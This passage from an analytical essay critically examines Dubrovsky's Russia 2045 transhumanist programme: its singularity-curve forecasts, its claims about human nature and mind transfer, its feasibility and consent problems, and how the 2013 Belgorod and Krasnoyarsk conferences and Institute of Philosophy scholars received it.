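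Critics object that the result depends on which events are counted. The biologist PZ Myers made this objection in 2009 to a similar chart by Kurzweil. People know the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely, so almost any list of great events will cluster near the present.

The effect on the date can be large. When a phase of *L* years ends, *L*/2 years of the series remain. Suppose the latest transition was the arrival of computers around 1950. If the previous one was the spread of steam power around 1830, the phase lasted 120 years and the series ends in 2010. If it was the start of the Industrial Revolution around 1760, the phase lasted 190 years and the series ends in 2045. A historian could defend either choice. Panov fitted a much longer list, which makes the overall shape more reliable. But transitions that geologists can date only to the nearest million years are no help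 in choosing between 2010 and 2045, so the date still depends on a few recent entries.

Defenders reply that different lists agree. Kurzweil combined fifteen of them, and in 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev fitted curves to Panov's list and to the one behind Kurzweil's chart and got end dates of 2027 and 2029. This agreement makes it unlikely that one person's choices created the pattern, but it can't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, since they all look back from the present. Both dates also fall well before the middle of the century, and Korotayev himself interprets the end date as the point after which change begins to slow down.

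There is a precedent for that. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population had grown along a similar curve for centuries and would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it stayed on that curve. The date has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, mainly because people had fewer children. The pattern did have to break, but it did so decades before 2026 and without the catastrophe that the curve seemed to imply.

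Nazaretyan told the New York congress that the vertical part of the curve could lead to decline, to stability at the level of complexity already reached, or to a breakthrough into something new. Dubrovsky mentions only ruin and a new stage of social organisation. If stability is possible, the curve is no reason to think that survival requires new bodies.

### Has human nature defeated every reform?

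Readers still recognise the types of people Theophrastus sketched, such as the flatterer and the miser. This shows that such people still exist, but not that they are as common as before or do as much harm. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England's homicide rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Genetic change is very unlikely to explain such a fast fall. Dubrovsky might reply that people were still disposed to violence but institutions restrained them. That is probably right, but his argument depends on institutions failing to do so.

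One of his own examples also shows that people can solve a global environmental problem without changing their nature. The earlier article lists holes in the ozone layer among the results of unrestrained consumption. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040. Koene's review names closing the ozone hole, alongside reaching the Moon, as something humanity can do when it has a common purpose. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than refrigerants, so this success doesn't guarantee another.

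The Soviet case also has other possible explanations. Central planners lacked the information that prices provide, and citizens had no peaceful way to remove a failing government. Alexander Nikiforov, a philosopher at Dubrovsky's institute, draws almost the opposite lesson in *What kind of future is humanity facing?* (2021). He argues that the communist ideal gave Soviet people's daily work a higher meaning, and he blames the present crisis on capitalism and the ideology of consumption that corporations promote. He proposes a collectivist ideology with limits on private property and markets. But Soviet planners, who had no shareholders to satisfy, drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. This supports Dubrovsky's suspicion that the crisis has a deeper cause than capitalism, but not his further claim that the cause is biological.

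### Would a new body remove egoism?

Dubrovsky's account of animals creates a problem for his argument. Animals have bodies, hunger and sexual drives, yet he says their needs stay stable. Bodily drives alone therefore can't explain why human wants grow without limit. The cause must include something particular to human minds, perhaps the desire for status or the ability to imagine having more. A faithful transfer of personality would preserve that too. Martin expected competition to continue. Dillow and Krasnove report his prediction that the people with the best technology would become a new aristocracy.

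Dubrovsky holds that altruism, like selfishness, has biological roots, and cites the geneticist Vladimir Efroimson on baboons that risk their lives to defend the troop against a leopard. He calls altruism ineradicable and makes it the foundation of neo-humanity. But if both traits come from biological evolution, leaving biology behind should weaken both or neither. Dubrovsky expects this change to "purify" the higher values and remove the lower drives, but he names no mechanism that would affect the two differently.

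Nikiforov, who criticizes the movement's manifesto without naming Dubrovsky, thinks that people in artificial bodies would lose the higher values. He argues that a being without sex or children would lose love and family ties, one that felt no pain would have no compassion, and one that didn't need others would have no friends. He assumes that an artificial body must lack these feelings and needs. But Dubrovsky's project is supposed to preserve conscious experience, so its engineers could presumably build in pain, attachment and dependence on others.

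They would then have brought back much of what makes people selfish. Someone who loves a particular child will usually favour that child over strangers, and someone who can suffer has a reason to protect himself first. Perhaps engineers could find a better balance than evolution did, but they would have to know what balance to aim for, which is an ethical question that a change of material does not settle.

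Dubrovsky describes a joint evolution of body, consciousness and social environment, along with individual self-improvement. This is more plausible than expecting a mechanical body alone to make people kind, but it relies heavily on education and social change, which he thinks have failed so far.

### The timetable and the people who didn't choose it

Even if artificial bodies worked as he hopes, they would have to arrive in time. The Avatar project promised an artificial carrier for consciousness by 2035 at the latest, and nothing so far suggests that it is coming. If it did arrive in 2035, moving eight billion people by 2050 would take more than 530 million transfers a year. By comparison, surgeons performed about 313 million operations of all kinds worldwide in 2012. Moving half of humanity might be enough to relieve the environment, but it would still take some 270 million transfers a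 year from the first year.

In New York, Kurzweil answered worries about access by comparing such technologies to mobile phones, which were expensive at first, when they worked badly, and became cheap once they worked well. He said prices tend to fall a thousandfold in ten years. On that schedule, mass use would begin around 2045, close to the time of the predicted crisis. Dubrovsky himself calls the change in mass consciousness a long evolutionary process, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilisation is in *Zeitnot*, or running out of time.

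Dubrovsky's best answer would be that the project could help before it succeeds, by giving people a common goal. He hopes Russia 2045 will catalyze a broad international movement. But people with their present bodies and nature would then have to cooperate on a huge scale, for decades and mostly for the benefit of others. If they can do that, they can probably also manage the easier tasks of cutting emissions and protecting forests.

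In the later article, Dubrovsky also offers an explanation for why they have not done so. People push the thought of death out of their minds to get on with life, and he thinks societies do the same with forecasts of disaster. He adds that the media give mass audiences the picture of the world they already want. This may well be true, but it also applies to his proposal, because a promise that technology will abolish death could be a very attractive way to avoid thinking about death.

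Dubrovsky would leave the decision to individuals with a great sense of mission and unreserved determination, who would attract supporters and need money, organisation and the backing of states. In the earlier article, he wants this movement to form under Russia's leadership. In the later one, he criticises the United Nations for not taking up the problem fifteen or twenty years before. Diamandis told the New York audience that no existing system of government could keep up with the pace of innovation, and he expected companies to shape the century instead. It is not obvious that either a determined minority or a company would have the right to choose a new form of life for everyone.

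Dubrovsky discusses cultural differences and thinks shared rules of conduct are more realistic than a single world citizenship. But neither article explains what would happen to people who preferred to keep their bodies. If they could refuse, those most attached to consumption would have the least reason to volunteer, so the environmental benefit would shrink. If they couldn't, the project would need the kind of force he says failed in the Soviet Union.

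Dubrovsky admits that such movements have often faded or "led to quite different results" from those intended, but answers that society has no other way to rebuild itself. The ozone treaty is one counterexample, since governments negotiated it and have amended it several times as the evidence changed. Vladislav Lektorsky, another philosopher at the Institute, argued in *Humanism versus Transhumanism* (2025) that transhumanist scenarios are dangerous ideological projects more than predictions. That criticism is too sweeping to apply to Dubrovsky, who wanted ethical and legal controls on new technology. But he proposed no way to stop or reverse the change if it went wrong, and people who had given up their biological bodies could not go back to them.

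## The edited volumes and the conferences in Belgorod and Krasnoyarsk

In 2013 Dubrovsky took the movement's programme to university philosophers across Russia through an edited book, two conferences and the journal *Philosophical Sciences* (*Filosofskie nauki*). Most of the speakers came from regional universities and the Academy's institutes, and some had worked for years on the ethics of medicine and technology. This audience was the most likely to work out the ethical and legal controls he wanted.

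### The book

The Moscow publisher MBA released *Global Future 2045. Convergent Technologies (NBICS) and Transhumanist Evolution* in 2013 on behalf of the movement's Scientific Council. Dubrovsky describes its subject as the approaching global crisis and the paths civilisation might take. At least two contributors were major figures from outside the movement's staff. Akop Nazaretyan, in part of his contribution, doubted that a personality would survive a change of body. Vyacheslav Stepin, a philosopher of science and president of the Russian Philosophical Society, contributed "A Break in the Development of Civilisation. Growth Points of New Values".

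Dubrovsky says, citing Stepin's chapter (pp. 10–25), that civilisation will enter a phase of "polyfurcation" by the middle of the century. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a point where a small change in conditions switches a system to a different pattern of behaviour. At a polyfurcation, the system could switch to any of several patterns. The Belgorod organisers also credited Stepin with the terms "dynamic chaos" and "phase transition".

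Nobody has named a quantity that would show how close a civilisation is to its own transition, as temperature shows how close water is to boiling, so these terms don't help anyone tell whether 2050 is a more dangerous date than 1950 was. They also raise a problem for the Avatar project, because if small accidents decide what happens near such a point, a plan with stages spread over thirty years will be very hard to follow.

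Stepin's earlier work fits the movement less well than these borrowings suggest. He contrasted traditional societies with a "technogenic" civilisation that prizes innovation and control of nature. He looked for new values within science, in fields such as ecology and biotechnology, where researchers are part of the system they study and can't ignore ethics. Dubrovsky uses the term "anthropological crisis" for a loss of purpose, and his remedy is to abandon the biological basis of the person. Stepin also used the term, in *Theoretical Knowledge* (2000), but he included in it the danger of destroying that biological and genetic basis.

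### Two conferences and three institutions

*Global Future 2045: Anthropological Crisis* (Kanaev, 2013) describes the Belgorod conference, and *Global Future 2045: Problems of Social and Cultural Transformations* (Kudashov, 2014) describes the Krasnoyarsk conference. Kanaev and Kudashov both wrote for *Philosophical Sciences*, and Kudashov chaired the Krasnoyarsk organising committee, so neither was an outsider.

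| | Belgorod | Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–12 April 2013 | 17–18 October 2013 |
| Participants | About 250, from more than 20 Russian regions and neighbouring countries | Scholars from 24 cities in Russia and neighbouring countries |
| Host | Belgorod State National Research University | Siberian Federal University |
| Dubrovsky's post | Member of the committee that Stepin chaired | Coordinator of the programme committee |
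| Dubrovsky's talk | Cybernetic evolution and moving consciousness to a non-biological material | Human nature, self-knowledge and the technological change of human beings |
| Round table on Russia 2045 | He summed up the discussion | He reported on the New York congress |

In their call for speakers for the Krasnoyarsk conference, Siberian Federal University and its partners (2013) list Dubrovsky as chair of the movement's Scientific Council, which settles a point that the two congress reviews leave open. He coordinated the programme, so he presumably approved the description. Six months earlier, the Belgorod conference programme (2013) listed only his posts at the Institute of Philosophy and the Academy's council on artificial intelligence. He may have become chair in between, or the Belgorod organisers may have left the title out.

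The Institute and the Academy's council organised the Belgorod conference together with Russia 2045 and the university. Six of the thirteen members of the main committee worked at the Institute. The call for the Krasnoyarsk conference lists the Institute and the council as organisers, though Kudashov omits the council. Some people belonged to both the academic bodies and the movement, including Alexander Nesterov, a philosopher from Samara who chaired the youth section of the Academy's council and was a coordinator of the movement.

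In 2012, the journal *Philosophical Sciences* published a notice of the movement's aims, which included modelling the brain and developing prosthetics. In issues 8 and 9 of 2013, it printed articles based on the Belgorod talks, beginning with one by Itskov. The organisers of both conferences also promised separate collections of papers, but it is uncertain whether either came out, so the journal is the safest source for what the speakers argued.

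This support gave the programme academic standing, but it didn't amount to agreement. In Krasnoyarsk Dubrovsky again argued that moving the mind into a non-biological system was safer than rebuilding the genome. O. V. Kvitko, a geneticist from the Belarusian Academy of Sciences, wanted the Avatar project to prioritise biological technologies. Vladimir Budanov, from Dubrovsky's own institute, said that a future society should restore the spirituality people had lost to technological civilisation instead of developing a new kind of human being. Kudashov writes that Budanov's path does not contradict the ideas of Russia 2045 at all. That is hard to accept, because restoring people's spirituality and replacing their bodies are different aims that would need different research.

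The demonstrations in Krasnoyarsk were more practical. Alexei Obydennov, a Paralympic athlete, showed the audience his bionic hand, and Alexander Kaplan remotely demonstrated one controlled from the brain. Both devices replace a missing limb for a person whose brain is intact, so doctors and patients could support them without accepting any of Dubrovsky's claims about consciousness.

### Who would approve or refuse a technology?

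In both his Belgorod talk and the article based on it, Dubrovsky demanded that the social sciences and humanities take the lead within NBICS by forecasting and judging new technologies. Their most ambitious task would be authorising innovations, since this would include the power to refuse them.

The American report that popularised the idea of converging technologies in 2002 used the acronym NBIC, for nano, bio, info and cogno. Russian authors later added the S in NBICS for a social component, but they did not always mean the same thing by it. *Philosophical Sciences* expanded it as "socio-humanitarian technologies" in its 2012 notice, while Dubrovsky and Itskov wrote of "social technologies" a year later. The wording matters because social technologies could include techniques for managing people, such as targeted advertising, which themselves need supervision.

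There is a good case for involving philosophers and lawyers early. An engineer can show that an artificial body works, but not whether the person in it still owns their house or is still married. Consent is even harder to settle. Dubrovsky expects the new body to change what people value, so a volunteer would be consenting on behalf of someone with different wishes. If these questions were left until the machine was ready, whoever owned it would decide them.

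Itskov (2013), in *The Global Future and the Public Movement "Russia 2045"*, agrees in a single sentence that the process needs research in the humanities, expert control, and legal and ethical standards. He gives much more space to his plans for a research centre, an online network, a business incubator, a charitable fund, an annual "Immortality" prize and regional coordinators. Experts would assess promising projects for investors, but nobody would have the power to reject a project on ethical grounds. He also writes that transhumanist change cannot be stopped, which would leave a panel of philosophers with little power to block it.

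In the same article, he called the movement's 25,000 supporters an "internet community" that he hoped to turn into a real force.

The conferences came closest to a working method when speakers discussed forecasting. In Belgorod, Elena Grebenshchikova described foresight projects, in which experts from several fields draw up a road map and planners then make specific decisions at each stage. Irina Aseeva, who also spoke there, gives a fuller account in *Human as NBIC Machine*, edited by the bioethicist Pavel Tishchenko (2014). Her tools include the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. She also wants officials, companies and the public to take part, so that society can judge whether an innovation is acceptable or even desirable before it reaches the market. Itskov's Avatar project had stages and dates,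 but he chose its goal before he invited the public to join.

Even a good forecast does not give anyone the authority to refuse. For comparison, Britain has had a body with that authority since 1991, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It grants or refuses licences for fertility clinics and research on human embryos, and at least half of its members must come from outside those professions. It also enforces limits set by Parliament, such as the 14-day limit on growing embryos in a laboratory.

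The Authority can work because a statute defines what needs a licence, and an embryo is easy to recognise. NBICS convergence takes in almost every new technology, so Dubrovsky's reviewers would first have to decide what to review. The same implant might restore a paralysed patient's speech or serve as a step towards Avatar C. Dubrovsky's demand is sensible, but he doesn't say who would appoint the reviewers, what standard they would apply or how an engineer could appeal.

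Another difficulty was that scholars in the humanities might just as easily have forbidden the change that Dubrovsky seems to have assumed they would guide. In December 2014 Boris Yudin, a philosopher of science at the Institute and editor of the journal *Chelovek* ("The Human Being"), led a round table on the human sciences at Belgorod. Klimova (2015), in *The Human Sciences: Vectors of Development*, reports that most participants rejected any interference with human nature, even taking tablets for a headache. Some argued that nobody may alter what God has given. Many of the participants taught in a faculty that included theology, so they don't represent Russian scholars in general. Still, a panel drawn from this group would have rejected the Avatar project.

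Svetlana Klimova, the Belgorod philosopher who wrote that report, asked whether the humanities should take on the more modest task of reducing the harm of "technological dehumanisation", first by analysing what is happening, then by helping with expert review and proposing prohibitions. Another participant, I. A. Maidanskaya, doubted that scholars could do even this just by deciding to, because the market and the state decide what science is for. She expected this to change only when automation had freed people from both.

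### Yudin, Klimova and Nesterov

Yudin sat on the committees of both 2013 conferences. He asked the Belgorod audience where the boundary lies between a human being and the next stage of development, and what the real values of transhumanism are, and he thought both questions were still open. He said that transhumanist projects are commercially attractive because they suit the expectations of a high-tech society, but that the transition must not mean giving up the higher values of humanism.

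Dubrovsky answers Yudin with neo-humanity, whose members would keep love, justice and freedom. He specifies which values should survive but not where the boundary of the human lies, and he may not need one. He could say that if a being loves and acts justly, it hardly matters whether it still counts as human. But nobody could check in advance whether it would love and act justly. Yudin's remark about commerce adds to the problem, because a profitable product can spread long before philosophers agree on what it does to people.

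At the 2014 round table, Yudin used smaller examples, such as a headache tablet. Both the tablet and a printed organ alter the body, yet most people object only to the larger change. He also discussed Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist from Britain who has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. The device was first meant to compensate for his disability, but it also lets him detect infrared light, which people can't normally see. A rule that permitted treatment but banned enhancement would therefore have to both permit and ban the device.

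Klimova was less friendly to the programme, although the organisers had made her a moderator of the round table on Russia 2045. In her Belgorod talk she pointed out that people identify a robot as another person when its body resembles theirs. She saw this as an expression of modern culture's tendency towards total control over the individual, which reaches its limit when engineers create a completely dependent being in human form. She thought robotics showed the anthropological crisis especially clearly, whereas Dubrovsky hoped it would help to end the crisis.

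Wanting to build a humanlike robot doesn't by itself show a wish to control people, since engineers also choose that shape so that a machine can use stairs and tools. But her worry about dependence does apply to the later Avatar stages. A person in an artificial body would need its maker for parts, power and software, and could die if the maker stopped supporting it. Patients have already lost this kind of support on a smaller scale. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with devices in their eyes that nobody could reliably repair.

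Nesterov, a supporter of the movement, criticised it at the Belgorod conference, saying that it needed to work out its ideology thoroughly. He defined ideology as a system of principles for how a person and public institutions interact. He argued that consumer society puts its greatest efforts into keeping people within biological and consumer limits, and that the ideology of evolutionary transhumanism should instead use science to develop their bodies, minds and spiritual lives.

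The organisers evidently listened. Ideology was not among the topics for Belgorod, but those for Krasnoyarsk included "forming the ideology of evolutionary transhumanism", and Nesterov joined Itskov and Dubrovsky as a moderator. In his proposal, Nesterov describes what institutions should aim at but not what they may do to a person who declines, which is what principles for dealing with institutions most need to settle.

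Kudashov told the Krasnoyarsk conference that the wish to transform human beings appeals to people who hate dependence and despair at the thought of not existing, and that it may be a product of the European Enlightenment and its utopias. He said many others find the idea alien. N. V. Omelchenko, also of Siberian Federal University, wanted philosophers to establish what makes someone human before anyone planned to change it. The reports don't record a reply from Dubrovsky to either. According to Kanaev, Dubrovsky ended the Belgorod round table by thanking participants for their practical proposals and critical remarks.

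### The human being as an "NBIC machine"

Some of the closest study of these ideas took place at Dubrovsky's own institute, where Tishchenko headed the bioethics sector. His group had a grant to examine the metaphysical assumptions behind projects to change people through technology. Its first collection, Tishchenko (2012), *Human–NBIC Machine*, appeared a year before the Belgorod conference. The group overlapped with the circle around the conferences. Yudin wrote for both of the group's "machine" volumes, and Vladimir Arshinov, who was on both conference committees, reviewed them before publication. One topic on the Belgorod programme repeats the title of Grebenshchikova's chapter in the 2012 collection.

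Yudin's chapter there is about how the image of a machine helps people understand living things. Biologists have often found the comparison useful, although he writes that the two are ordinarily opposites, since people design a machine to do what they want, while an organism lives and develops independently of their plans. He divides a scientific explanation into a logical structure, operations that people know how to perform, and an image or analogy. He insists that the image is part of the explanation's content and isn't just a way of presenting it. The same logical structure can also have different images.

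Yudin illustrates this with theories of evolution, but his method also works well on Dubrovsky's argument for moving a mind. The logical structure of that argument is isofunctionalism, and the artificial tooth supplies both the familiar operation and the image. Part of the argument's force comes from this choice of example. If Dubrovsky had used a candle flame, which lasts only as long as the wax burns and has no separate part to take out and replace, his logic would be the same, but far fewer people would find it obvious that the replacements could go on without limit.

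Tishchenko closed the 2012 collection with an essay on the Gulag and the "megamachine", the historian Lewis Mumford's term for a society that organises people like parts of a machine. A year later, Itskov told the Belgorod conference that Russia needed a new "megaproject" to inspire its scientists. He meant voluntary work for a high ideal, and his plans included nothing like forced labour. But Soviet leaders had also promised a new human being, and Dubrovsky held that force could not produce one.

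The 2014 collection dealt more directly with the movement's sources. In it, Tishchenko rereads Turchin, co-author of the *Cybernetic Manifesto*, and Olga Popova has an essay called "Immortal Machines". A year later the group published another volume, *Philosophical Analysis of Projects for Constructing the Human* (Tishchenko 2015).

Andrei Voronin, a member of the same sector, argues in *Time and Eternity in the Project "Russia 2045"* (2015) that eternity is a value rather than an endless amount of time. People attach this value to the most important parts of life, such as love, devotion, care and the continuation of a family. In that sense, a short life can contain something eternal that an endless life might lack.

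It is unclear whether Dubrovsky ever answered the group directly, but his Belgorod article already addresses a related objection, that if death lost its meaning, life would too. He accepts that many present purposes would disappear and asks readers to consider how noble most of them are. He says that death has a deep meaning in biological evolution but none in cybernetic evolution, and that people who object are judging the future by their own narrow aims.

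This doesn't fully answer Voronin's point. Love and care are among the values Dubrovsky wants to keep, so he can't dismiss them as narrow. He could rightly say that more time gives people more opportunity to care for one another, but then the value lies in the caring, and immortality is useful only as far as it helps people do that.

### Later use of the books and Dubrovsky's later writing

The clearest later use of the movement's 2013 book is by Gubanov and Cheremnykh, who in 2024 quoted the contribution by Nazaretyan, one of the movement's doubters. They had already taken up the contrast between neo-humanity and posthumanity that Dubrovsky drew in his Belgorod article. In *Our Future: Neo-human or Post-human?* (2023), they divide the world transhumanist movement into a moderate and a radical wing and ask what kind of being the changes will finally produce.

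Interest in NBICS also continued at the Institute, but without the movement's timetable. *The Information Society and the NBICS Revolution* (Alekseeva and Arshinov, 2016) examines NBICS through the philosophy of complex systems. The Institute printed 500 copies, so the discussion remained among specialists. Yudin's essays on bioethics and the limits of the human were published as a book after his death. The philosopher Kirill Martynov, reviewing the book in *At the Last Frontier of Science*, calls Yudin a systematic thinker who worked in Russian on subjects of current importance.

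Dubrovsky kept the 2013 diagnosis but applied it to a different technology. In *The Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Global Crisis of Earth's Civilisation* (Dubrovsky, 2022), he examines artificial general intelligence, which he regards as a qualitatively new stage in the field. The subtitle describes the paper as an analysis of "socio-humanitarian problems", so at 93 he still thought the humanities had a role in judging new machines. It is less clear whether he still expected people to transfer their minds to machines.
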